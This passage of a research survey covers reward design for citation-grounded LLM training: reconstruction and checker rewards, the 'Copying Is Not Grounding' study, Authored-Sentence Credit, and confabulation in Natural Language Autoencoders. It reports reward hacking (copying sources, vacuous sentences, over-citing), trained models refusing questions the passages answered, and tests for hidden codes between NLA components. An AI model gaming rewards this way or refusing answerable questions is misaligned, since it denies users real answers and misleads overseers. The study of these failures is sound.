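The correction matters when training compares different claims, which it must do for the model to learn to write better ones. Without it, a policy could raise its reward by switching to well-known facts and citing almost anything. When a procedure like SelfCite chooses between citations for one fixed claim, the correction subtracts the same number from every candidate's score, so it doesn't affect the choice.

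With the correction, the policy has the opposite incentive. The claim about the Eiffel Tower is true and well cited, yet it earns less than a hundredth of the reward for the claim about the lighthouse. Under GRPO, an answer with the background a reader needs could score lower than one made up of obscure details. Claims that repeat a source's errors could earn especially high rewards, because a false statement is usually improbable until the reconstructor reads it in the source. If a page gave Chicago's population as 27 million, a claim repeating that figure would earn more than a claim citing a page with the true figure of 2.7 million. Capping the reward would keep obscure claims from dominating, but common knowledge would still earn almost nothing. Checking directly whether the passage supports the claim would work better for common knowledge.

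### Choosing the baseline

The subtraction creates another shortcut if the model being trained also computes the no-evidence probability, because it can then raise its reward by becoming worse at predicting the claim without evidence. *SignRAG* (2026), which trains a sign-language translator to use retrieved material, guards against this. The model being trained computes the probability of a translation with the retrieved material, and a frozen earlier copy computes it without that material.

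Using two different models causes a smaller problem. Suppose retrieval never contributes anything and both models start at a probability of 0.5. If the policy becomes a more confident translator and reaches 0.7, its reward rises by log(0.7 / 0.5), or about 0.34. A single frozen reconstructor for both terms would avoid both problems, but it would not benefit from what the policy learns.

*RLP* (2025) uses a reward of the same form to teach reasoning during a model's initial training. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token, and the reward is the increase in the actual token's log-probability over a baseline without the thought. The paper proves that, on average, this reward equals the reduction in prediction error. This result supports using the baseline correction to measure how useful a piece of text is for prediction, but a passage can help predict a claim without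 supporting it.

An alternative baseline is mismatched evidence. Instead of reading nothing, the reconstructor reads a passage that belongs to another claim:

reward = log p(claim | cited passage) − log p(claim | mismatched passage)

Using a mismatched passage keeps the input's length and format similar, so the difference in probability is less likely to reflect how the model reacts to an empty prompt. The choice of passage determines what the comparison tests. Any text about the Carrow Point lighthouse will make the claim about 1874 more probable than a passage about chemistry does, but only a text that helps with the date will score well against the passage about the lighthouse's summer visitors. Claims that are common knowledge still get almost no reward, because the reconstructor can regenerate them from the mismatched passage too.

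Denamganaï uses this kind of control to evaluate models, though not to train them. A judge model reads a conversation and tries to rank a true description of it above eight false ones. With the right conversation, it scored 0.999 to 1.000, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With a conversation that belonged to a different set of descriptions, it still scored 0.60, so the judge could partly infer the answer from the descriptions alone. Denamganaï therefore measures improvement from 0.60 instead of from chance. A score of 0.70 is then 25% of the possible improvement, compared with 40% if measured from chance.

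### Measuring similarity

Researchers also have to decide how close a reconstruction must be to the original. The embedding similarity that An and colleagues use is a reasonable way to give partial credit for long questions with several parts, but it is risky for factual claims, because two sentences that differ by only one word can have opposite meanings.

The simplest possible embedding, a count of the words in each sentence, shows the problem. The table gives the cosine similarity of three sentences to the claim "The lamp at Carrow Point was lit in 1874":

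| Reconstruction | Similarity | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp at Carrow Point was not lit in 1874 | 0.95 | No |
| The lamp at Carrow Point was lit in 1784 | 0.89 | No |
| In 1874 keepers first lit the Carrow Point lamp | 0.78 | Nearly |

The two false sentences score higher than the accurate paraphrase. Modern embedding models recognize paraphrases far better than this, but they reduce a sentence to one list of numbers, on which a single digit or "not" may have little effect. An and colleagues don't report how their model scores such pairs.

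Likelihood is much more sensitive to a changed number. Suppose the reconstructor gives each of the claim's nine words a probability of 0.9, for an average log-probability of −0.11. If the cited passage has the wrong year and the probability of "1874" falls to 0.001, the average drops to −0.86. In a forty-word claim, the same error would lower the average by only 0.17, so averaging over length can hide an error in a long sentence.

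It also matters that the reward uses the logarithm of the probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that rewarding the plain probability of a reference answer is equivalent, on average, to sampling an answer and checking for an exact match. If that probability starts near zero, the model learns almost nothing. This happens with long sentences even when the reconstructor does well, since a forty-word claim has a probability of only about 1.5% if each word has a probability of 0.9. The logarithm still distinguishes poor reconstructions from much worse ones when both probabilities are near zero.

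Likelihood's main drawback is that it depends on the exact wording. A supported claim in unusual words can score lower than an unsupported one in words to which the reconstructor assigns a higher probability.

Exact match works for short answers like those in *R-C2* but is too strict for most other purposes. After Kong and colleagues trained their model to propose starting materials for a product, its exact matches with the reference answers fell from 17.1% to 15.1%, but the chemical similarity between its proposals and those answers rose from 0.650 to 0.671. The trained model tended to write out the whole reaction, and the references contained only the main part, so exact match counted the longer answers as wrong even when the chemistry was reasonable.

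### Checking the recovered facts exactly

Certificates allow a more precise measure, because a program can extract every fact from them. Rodriguez and colleagues compare the original certificate with the rebuilt one and count a round trip as *sound* if the rebuilt certificate contains no fact that the original lacks, so one wrong step is enough to fail. BERTScore, an embedding-based score that compares the words of an explanation with those of a reference, is much less sensitive to these failures. It averaged 0.95 for sound explanations and 0.88 for unsound ones.

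The study's main result is that 90.0% of the explanations for 420 test certificates were sound, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general-purpose models. The certificates described financial compliance processes, with steps such as sanctions screening.

The trained pair reached 90.0% by choosing among 37 settings. Its best single setting scored 61.7%, well below the general-purpose models. For some types of certificate, the researchers chose one setting in advance. For the others, they generated an explanation with every setting and kept the one whose rebuilt certificate contained the most facts from the original. This is legitimate in practice, since the original certificate is available whenever someone wants it explained. But the researchers used the same reconstruction to choose the explanations and to grade them, and they gave the general-purpose models no such selection step.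 Rodriguez and colleagues argue that adding one would be too slow and expensive, which has no bearing on the quality of the explanations.

The two scores also come from different reconstructors. Each general-purpose pair rebuilt its own certificates, so some of its failures may have been good explanations that the second model misread. Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often their own reconstructor made this error, but not how often the others did.

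The study has no measure of faithfulness independent of the round trip. BERTScore measures similarity to the reference explanations. The people who run the compliance processes found the explanations understandable and useful, but there was no formal human evaluation. Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound on faithfulness because their reconstructor sometimes fails on a good explanation. It is a lower bound only if the reconstructor rarely succeeds on a bad explanation, and picking the best of 37 attempts makes lucky successes more likely. Experts could settle much of this by comparing a hundred of the selected explanations with their certificates.

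Ordinary prose has no complete list of facts to extract, so most citations can't be checked this strictly. A program could still compare the names, dates and quantities in a claim with those in its reconstruction, and score the rest by likelihood. That would catch a changed year but not every negation.

### Conclusions that go beyond the sources

All of these measures favor claims that a reconstructor can predict from the evidence. A good synthesis may be hard to predict because it combines sources in a way nobody had thought of.

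Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) ran an extreme test in *Reconstruction*. They took 643 recent papers from five Nature journals and the oral presentations at a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they gave a model the titles and abstracts of only those cited works published before it, and asked for five guesses at the paper's main idea. They replaced the identities of the cited works with neutral labels and didn't show the guessing models the paper itself. Other models judged whether each guess matched.

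Seven leading models matched the real idea with 3.4% to 15.0% of their guesses, depending on the model and field. A system in which four models criticized one another's guesses and held a tournament to select the best averaged 36.0%. Most of that improvement came from more correct guesses about papers that a single model had already guessed correctly at least once. The tournament system got at least one of its five guesses right for 57.1% of papers, compared with 55.1% for the best single model in each field.

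These figures could be too high because the models may have seen some of the papers in training. On papers that became public after 22 March 2026, the tournament system averaged 31.1%, but those papers also came from a different mix of fields. Chen, Fei and colleagues haven't yet compared the judges' decisions with human ones, so the figures could be wrong in either direction.

The benchmark doesn't train a model, and it covers research ideas rather than cited claims. A paper's references aren't supposed to establish its idea, which usually depends on new experiments, so the results exaggerate the problem for ordinary writing. But they suggest that a reward for recovering ideas from their sources would give low scores to many ideas that expert reviewers considered valuable.

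A reconstructor may fail to recover a claim even when the cited passages support it. For example, one passage states that the Carrow Point light is visible for 18 miles, and another that a certain reef lies 20 miles away. A writer concludes that sailors at the reef couldn't see the light. The conclusion follows, but a reconstructor with the two passages could write many other sentences instead.

Suppose the reconstructor gives the conclusion a probability of 0.0001 with the passages and 0.0000001 without them. The plain reward is about −9.2, far below the −0.11 for the claim about 1874. The corrected reward is about 6.9, because the passages made the conclusion a thousand times more probable. The corrected reward can therefore favor a synthesis that the reconstructor would almost never write by itself, which is an advantage over measures that compare generated texts.

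The corrected reward still favors repetition over synthesis. If another claim is just as improbable without evidence but repeats a cited sentence, its probability might rise to 0.90 with the evidence, for a corrected reward of 16.0. Letting the reconstructor reason before it scores the claim might narrow the gap, because it could infer that 20 miles is too far.

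## Rewards for supported sentences, and how copying satisfies them

A reward can also test support directly. A *checker* is a model that reads a passage and a claim, then estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. This is easier than reconstruction because the checker doesn't have to produce the claim.

The two tests can disagree in either direction. A reconstructor gives a sound conclusion like the one about the reef and the lighthouse a tiny probability, even though a checker can confirm it. The probabilities of everything a reconstructor might write add up to 1, so if the passages support a thousand different sentences, those sentences can't average more than 0.001 each, whereas a checker can give all of them a probability near 1. A reconstructor can also regenerate a famous fact from memory when the passage doesn't contain it, but a good checker would reject that claim.

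Researchers have already used checkers to train what models write, though nobody appears to have trained them by regenerating claims from their citations. Training with checkers can improve support, but it has also shown that models can take a shortcut by copying sentences from their sources. This shortcut probably affects reconstruction too.

### Training on direct checks

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer questions from the American bar exam, explaining each answer. For the medical task, a frozen checker compares the explanation with one section of the record or one retrieved document at a time, always combined with the patient's main complaint and recent history. The score for each comparison is the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction. The score with the largest absolute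 value determines the grounding reward, which has twice the weight of the correctness reward.

After GRPO training, the share of a 3-billion-parameter model's diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Its F1 score for the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. On the bar exam, the share of an 8-billion-parameter model's correct answers that were supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%.

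The grounding reward doesn't explain the better diagnoses. The 3-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 57.5 when trained without it. Adding it lowered F1 to 54.5 and raised the average grounding score from 0.56 to 0.77. The size of the gains in support is also uncertain, because the same checker supplied both the reward and the main measurements. When Tamo and colleagues used a different checker, the share of correct and supported diagnoses still rose in all five models, but by only 1 to 16 points. They suggest that the second checker was less sensitive because it had no biomedical training. The policies may also have learned what the first checker tends to accept.

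Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used a stricter check that involves citations. Suppose the question is when the designer of the Carrow Point lighthouse died. A language model first splits it into two statements with placeholders: "ENTITY 1 designed the Carrow Point lighthouse" and "ENTITY 1 died in ENTITY 0". An agent's response satisfies a statement if it meets three conditions:

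- It names whoever or whatever belongs in each placeholder.
- The pages it cites support the completed statement.
- The statement connects to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements.

These placeholders stand for names that the agent has to find and prove, unlike the tags in masked search records. Only responses with the correct final answer receive the reward, which is the share of statements satisfied. The check considers at most 20 pages because agents could otherwise cite pages indiscriminately, much as SelfCite's model learned to cite longer passages.

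With a long context, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the new reward averaged 8.0 points more across four search benchmarks than one rewarded only for correct answers. The gain for the 30-billion-parameter agent was 6.0 points. Zhang and colleagues also counted satisfied statements on questions that all their larger agents had solved, which had 10.1 statements on average. Rewarding only correct answers lowered the number satisfied from 4.5 before reinforcement learning to 4.0. Training with the new reward instead raised it to 5.2, which still left about half of the statements without a complete chain of support.

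Without the third condition, agents found names that fitted isolated statements but were unrelated to the answer, and the smaller agent's average score fell from 36.6 to 31.9. The method needs known answers and questions that state all their requirements, which real research requests rarely do.

*Beyond Correctness*, the audit of search agents' reasoning, also describes training an agent with rewards for using search results properly and for giving answers that follow from its reasoning. The agent was about 14% more faithful in using search results and 7.7% more faithful in basing answers on its reasoning than a similar Search-R1 agent.

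Training on support alone can fail badly, because a policy can earn reward by making safe but useless statements. These three methods also reward correct answers, which limits what a policy can gain that way.

### Why copying raises the reward

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied the simplest reward of this kind. A model receives a question and some passages and writes an answer. A checker estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence, and the reward is the share of sentences that score at least 0.5. The answers contain no citations, so the checker tests each sentence against all the passages together rather than against the ones it cites.

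A sentence counts as *copied* if at least half of its words lie in word-for-word matches of at least five words with the passages. All other sentences are *authored*. ASQA is a set of ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. When the untrained Qwen3.5-9B model answered questions from ASQA, the checker rejected 15.3% of the authored sentences and 4.2% of the copied ones.

Human annotations show the same pattern, so the checker alone doesn't explain it. In a separate collection of about 131,000 sentences, annotators had marked errors in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. Because copying reliably avoids unsupported statements, a reward for support encourages more of it, whether or not the model gets any better at writing.

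The effect follows from simple algebra. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts, and let ρ = n_c/n be the copied share of the sentences. The reward is the number of accepted sentences divided by the total:

R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a) / n = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a

Rearranging gives

R = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

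If the checker accepts more copied sentences than authored ones, s_c − s_a is positive and the reward rises in a straight line with the copied share. For example, take s_a = 0.80 and s_c = 0.96:

| Copied share of sentences (ρ) | Support among authored sentences | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.848 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.928 |
| 0.3 | 0.914 | 0.914 + 0.3 × 0.046 ≈ 0.928 |

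In a ten-sentence answer, copying five more sentences raises the reward from 0.848 to 0.928 without improving the writing. To get the same increase without more copying, the model would have to cut the share of its own sentences that are unsupported from 20% to 8.6%, which is far harder to learn than copying.

The formula holds exactly for any answer, but the two support rates may change as a model copies more. For instance, a model might copy where it would otherwise have made a mistake, which would also raise s_a. Pham and colleagues therefore compared real answers to the same question. Answers that copied more received higher rewards with each of their four models on each of four datasets. Even choosing the best of eight answers, without any training, increased the amount of copying.

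### What the trained model did

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. The table shows the results on ASQA. *Copy share* is the percentage of words in an answer that are part of word-for-word matches, so it differs slightly from ρ, which counts sentences. *Exact match* measures how many of the known short answers appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
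|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8 |

With plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum of 100 while the answers became much worse. The copy share nearly doubled, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact match fell by almost 18 points. By the end, 81.0% of the answers contained no authored sentence, even though the model was prompted to answer in its own words.

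Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also increased copying. Pham and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing pairs in which both answers copied almost equally, but the copy share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

Llama-3.1-8B satisfied the same reward differently, by answering with vague sentences like "A song was released." and "A film was made." Its reward reached 99.8 while exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. Its copy share also fell, from 45.5% to 4.6%, so the model would have appeared to improve if only copying had been measured.

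### Penalties that lead to empty answers and refusals

Pham and colleagues call a sentence *vacuous* if the checker accepts it given only the question. For example, a question about when a song came out already implies that someone released it, so a sentence saying only that would be vacuous. Before training, 21.5% of Qwen3.5-9B's supported authored sentences on ASQA were vacuous.

The first countermeasure was a KL penalty, the usual GRPO term that penalizes a policy for drifting from its starting model, which the plain GRPO run had omitted. With the penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but the vacuous share rose to 28.5% and the refusal rate more than doubled. The effect was worse on two datasets of harder questions outside the training data, where the two Qwen models trained this way refused between 44% and 76% of the questions.

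Some of these refusals were plainly wrong. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the smaller Qwen model replied that the passages did not contain the answer, even though the passage states that California doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery.

A stronger KL penalty probably wouldn't help much. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

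(probability under the starting model) × exp(R/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Raising β makes the policy less responsive to the reward as a whole. It doesn't make the policy respond more to good writing than to shortcuts.

The second countermeasure subtracted a penalty proportional to the copy share. The researchers set the penalty's size to the difference in support rates between copied and authored sentences, so that copying would give no advantage on average. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the vacuous share rose to 67.4% and the model refused 64.5% of the questions. Refusals contain no copied text, and the checker must have accepted most of them for the reward to reach 92.0. Across all the models and datasets, about 47% of the refusals after this training were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

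Rewards for factual accuracy lead to similar problems. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions without any passages and checked its claims against web search results. They added rewards for detail, meaning the number of supported facts, and for relevance, meaning whether a judge preferred the answer to one from the starting model. In the last column of the table, GPT-4o made the same kind of comparison for the final test:

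| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

One model gave the most accurate and most detailed answers, but GPT-4o rated them lowest. They were full of general statements that were true but not very relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

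Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Eat Your Precision* that rewarding a model for covering every item on a checklist, instead of for accuracy, produced long answers with unnecessary or incorrect material. On one set of medical questions, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's only 10.6% of the time. A reward that also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct raised this to 68.0%.

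### How Authored-Sentence Credit works

Pham and colleagues propose a reward called *Authored-Sentence Credit*. It applies three tests to each sentence, and a sentence that fails any of them gets zero credit:

1. The *copy test* requires less than half of the sentence's words to lie in word-for-word matches with the passages.
2. The *vacuity test* requires the checker to give the sentence a support probability below 0.5 when it reads only the question.
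3. The *support test* requires a support probability above 0.5 when the checker reads the passages.

A sentence that passes all three earns a credit that depends on its support probability p:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.58 at p = 0.75, and 1 at p = 1, so the reward favors sentences the checker is more certain about.

The method also changes how GRPO uses the reward. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces copied sentences in high-scoring answers and discourages good sentences in low-scoring ones. Authored-Sentence Credit applies GRPO's advantage formula to individual sentences, comparing each one with every sentence in all the answers sampled for the question.

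In this invented example, the question is when the Carrow Point lighthouse first operated. The model has passage A, which gives the date as 3 March 1874. The first two sentences are the first answer, and the last two are the second.

| Sentence | Kind | Advantage under GRPO | Credit | Advantage under the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keepers lit the lamp of the Carrow Point lighthouse for the first time in 1874 | Copied | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
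| The lighthouse began operating | Vacuous | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Its first night of service was in March 1874 | Authored and supported | −1.00 | 0.9 | +1.73 |
| It replaced an older lighthouse | Authored and unsupported | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the simple support reward, the first answer scores 1.0 and the second 0.5. GRPO makes both sentences of the first answer more likely and both sentences of the second less likely, including the only one of the four that is informative, supported and in the model's own words. The new method makes only that sentence more likely.

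Whole-answer advantages distinguish poorly between sentences in real answers. Pham and colleagues calculated these advantages for answers from their untrained models. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, GRPO would have reinforced 75.5% of those that were authored, informative and supported, but also 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

The method provably never gives a positive advantage to a sentence that fails a test. Such a sentence gets zero credit, the lowest possible, so it can't be above the group's mean. But the guarantee doesn't cover a false sentence that the checker accepts, or a close paraphrase that passes the copy test.

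The method also discourages quotation even when quoting is the best choice. The copied sentence in the example answers the question well. A reader may prefer the source's exact words for a legal definition or a dosage, and Pham and colleagues note that ordinary support rewards already encourage quoting them.

### How well it works

The experiments covered four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, each trained and then tested on five datasets, three of which were absent from training. Gemma-4-31B, which had no part in the training, judged which authored sentences were errors, and a separate checker counted the supported ones. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five datasets. "Separate sentence scores" means comparing sentences individually without the copy and vacuity tests.

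| Training | Errors among authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| Support reward with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Separate sentence scores | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

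The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate, but only because the model hardly answers anything. Authored-Sentence Credit is the only method in the table that both reduced errors and increased the amount of supported writing. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, it lowered the authored error rate by a median of 38% and increased supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. It also reduced copying, vacuous sentences and refusals in every combination.

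Without the copy and vacuity tests, the version that compared sentences individually copied more than the untrained model in every combination. Removing only the copy test from the full method raised Qwen3.5-9B's copy share from 22.2% to 33.3%. Removing only the vacuity test raised its error rate on one of the unfamiliar datasets from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Human annotators confirmed that errors fell, but by less than the judge model had measured. They checked one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 250 questions, before and after training. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a relative drop of about 25%. The judge model's labels gave a 38% drop for the same model and dataset. With only 250 questions, some of that difference could be chance.

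The 46% rise in supported authored sentences probably overstates the benefit to readers, because some of these sentences replace copied ones that were also supported. When the judge broke reference answers into key points, the share of points that the models covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. The trained models therefore seem to have put more material into their own words and added some detail, without answering the questions much more completely.

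Comparisons of whole answers fit this interpretation. Two judge models preferred the new answers to the untrained models' answers 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, effectively a tie. Human annotators preferred the new answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the old one in 12, with no preference in the rest. This favors the new method, but the sample is too small to be convincing. The method's main achievement is reducing unsupported statements without making answers worse. The three alternatives did worse overall. Both judges preferred the untrained models' answers to theirs, even though all three earned rewards about as high as Authored-Sentence Credit's or higher.

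### What the method still gets wrong

None of the three tests measures relevance, and the method discourages even correct refusals. The judge found that most of the untrained models' refusals were correct, since the passages did not answer the question in 85.4% of those cases. After training, the models answered most of these questions anyway. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in those answers were errors, but the judge preferred the new answer to the original refusal only 32.3% of the time. The models had apparently learned to write supported sentences that didn't answer the question, much like the reply about Leon Wildes. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a reward for justified refusals.

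The copy test detects only word-for-word matches, so a model could learn to change just enough words to pass it. There is little sign of this. In 17 of the 20 combinations, the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones. Fewer of their authored sentences had a copy share just below the 50% limit (9.2%, compared with 11.3%). Longer training or larger models could still change this. Also, each competing method had only one training run per model.

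The error rates also depend on an imperfect judge. On answers with human labels, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences) was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the checker used in training.

### Why reconstruction probably rewards copying too

A copied sentence is the easiest kind to regenerate, because its exact words are in the cited text given to the reconstructor. A reward for regenerating claims from that text should therefore also encourage copying. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have measured copying under such a reward.

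The algebra is the same for any score averaged over sentences. Let m_c be the average reconstruction score of copied sentences and m_a that of authored ones:

average score = m_a + ρ (m_c − m_a)

The incentive to copy may well be stronger with a reconstruction score than with a checker. A checker favors copying only because authored sentences contain more errors. If a model learned to write without errors, s_a would rise to match s_c, and copying would no longer increase the reward. A reconstruction score would still favor copying, because it depends on wording as well as content.

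For example, compare an exact copy of passage A with the sentence "The light at Carrow Point entered service in early March 1874." The passage fully supports both, so a good checker would give both a score near 1. Suppose a reconstructor that reads the passage assigns the words of the copy an average probability of 0.95 and those of the paraphrase 0.50. Their reconstruction scores would be log 0.95 ≈ −0.05 for the copy and log 0.50 ≈ −0.69 for the paraphrase. GRPO would reinforce the copy even though both sentences report the same fact correctly.

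Subtracting the sentence's probability without the evidence wouldn't remove the advantage of copying, because a copied sentence is usually as hard to guess without the passage as a paraphrase. Letting the reconstructor write its own version and comparing meanings would narrow the gap between copies and paraphrases. But a reconstructor tends to reuse the passage's words, so a copy would probably still match best.

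The nearest real test is Tan and colleagues' evidence reward, which measures how much less probable a response becomes without a supporting document. In an example they examined token by token, tokens taken from the documents, such as document numbers and dates, consistently received high scores. They interpret this as the model using its evidence, but a reward that favored copying would produce the same pattern. Some phrases that linked one fact to another also scored well, so the reward did not favor only copied words.

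SelfCite avoids the problem because it keeps the claims fixed and changes only the citations. *Recon*, the method for predicting what people say, addresses it by penalizing repetition. For claims, Pham and colleagues' results suggest that subtracting a penalty from the whole answer's score could lead to empty sentences and refusals instead of copying. Giving copied sentences no credit and comparing sentences individually looks more promising.

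Even that might not be enough for reconstruction. Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences from two untrained models by how closely they resembled a sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar third, so it already favored close paraphrases somewhat. Under reconstruction, nearly every extra shared word should raise the score, which would push a policy toward sentences that barely pass the copy test.

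Tracking copy share, answer length and refusals during training would be an easy way to find out. In the plain GRPO run, answers got noticeably shorter within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the halfway point.

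## Does better reconstruction make claims truer? Evidence from descriptions of model activations

Nobody appears to have trained a model on a round trip through cited text and then checked its claims one by one. Researchers have done both round-trip training and claim checking with *Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An NLA describes a language model's internal activity in English, and training rewards descriptions from which a second model can recover that activity. The source is a list of numbers instead of a passage, but the descriptions consist of claims, many of which researchers can check.

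Training makes the descriptions more informative, but most of their specific claims are false. In three open models, the share of unsupported claims grew as reconstruction improved.

### From an activation to a description and back

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the token's *activation*. The activation reflects the token, the text before it and sometimes what the model is about to write, but people can't read any of this from the numbers.

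Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations into text with two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z, usually four or five short snippets. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two:

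h → z → ĥ, with loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Both copies are trained at the same time. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression toward the real activations, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

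FVE = 1 − loss / (error from guessing the average)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's loss were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

The loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a model reading them might be attending to, and both copies learn from these summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a KL penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style.

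### Signs that the descriptions become more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information that an activation should contain, and checked whether a reader could get it from the description. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%.

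They also tested whether the model uses the information in a description. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they scaled up the difference enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but it is good evidence that this description had captured information the model was using.

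The descriptions have also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Long before the model switched, the descriptions mentioned the other language and implied that the user was not really an English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

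### True themes and false details

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text that Opus 4.6 had been reading. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. For example, one description correctly conveyed that the passage concerned Korean historical records, but also named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

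The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. This is surprising because when they deleted single claims from the descriptions, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, so training should favor true claims. But removing a false claim on a related subject also hurt more than removing an unrelated false one. The wrong Korean source still points toward Korean royal history, so naming it probably brings the estimate closer to the real activation than naming no source would.

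Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for private codes between the two copies. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow with training, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

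| Change to the description | Share of the reconstruction score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

These results make a code based on punctuation or phrasing unlikely. They don't rule out a code in which one name stands for another, because a paraphrase normally keeps the names.

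### Rising confabulation in open models

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and tracked how the descriptions changed. In separate tasks, one judge model answered questions from the description alone, checked each claim against the source text, and counted defects in the writing without seeing the source.

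In one example, the source text gives the real name of a performer known as Jonn Hart. The description conveys that the text is about someone's real name, but gives three names, all wrong. It would help a judge identify the topic but mislead anyone who wanted to know the performer's real name.

By the end of training, the judge correctly classified the source text from the descriptions 78% to 84% of the time. It also rated 78% to 84% of the descriptions' claims as unsupported or contradicted. For the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, that share was between 76% and 93%.

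Lek and colleagues combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, which correlated with the FVE during training at 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two quantities that rise during a run will be correlated, and part of the index measures bad writing. Still, the share of unsupported claims rose along with the FVE, which counts against the idea that better reconstruction makes claims truer.

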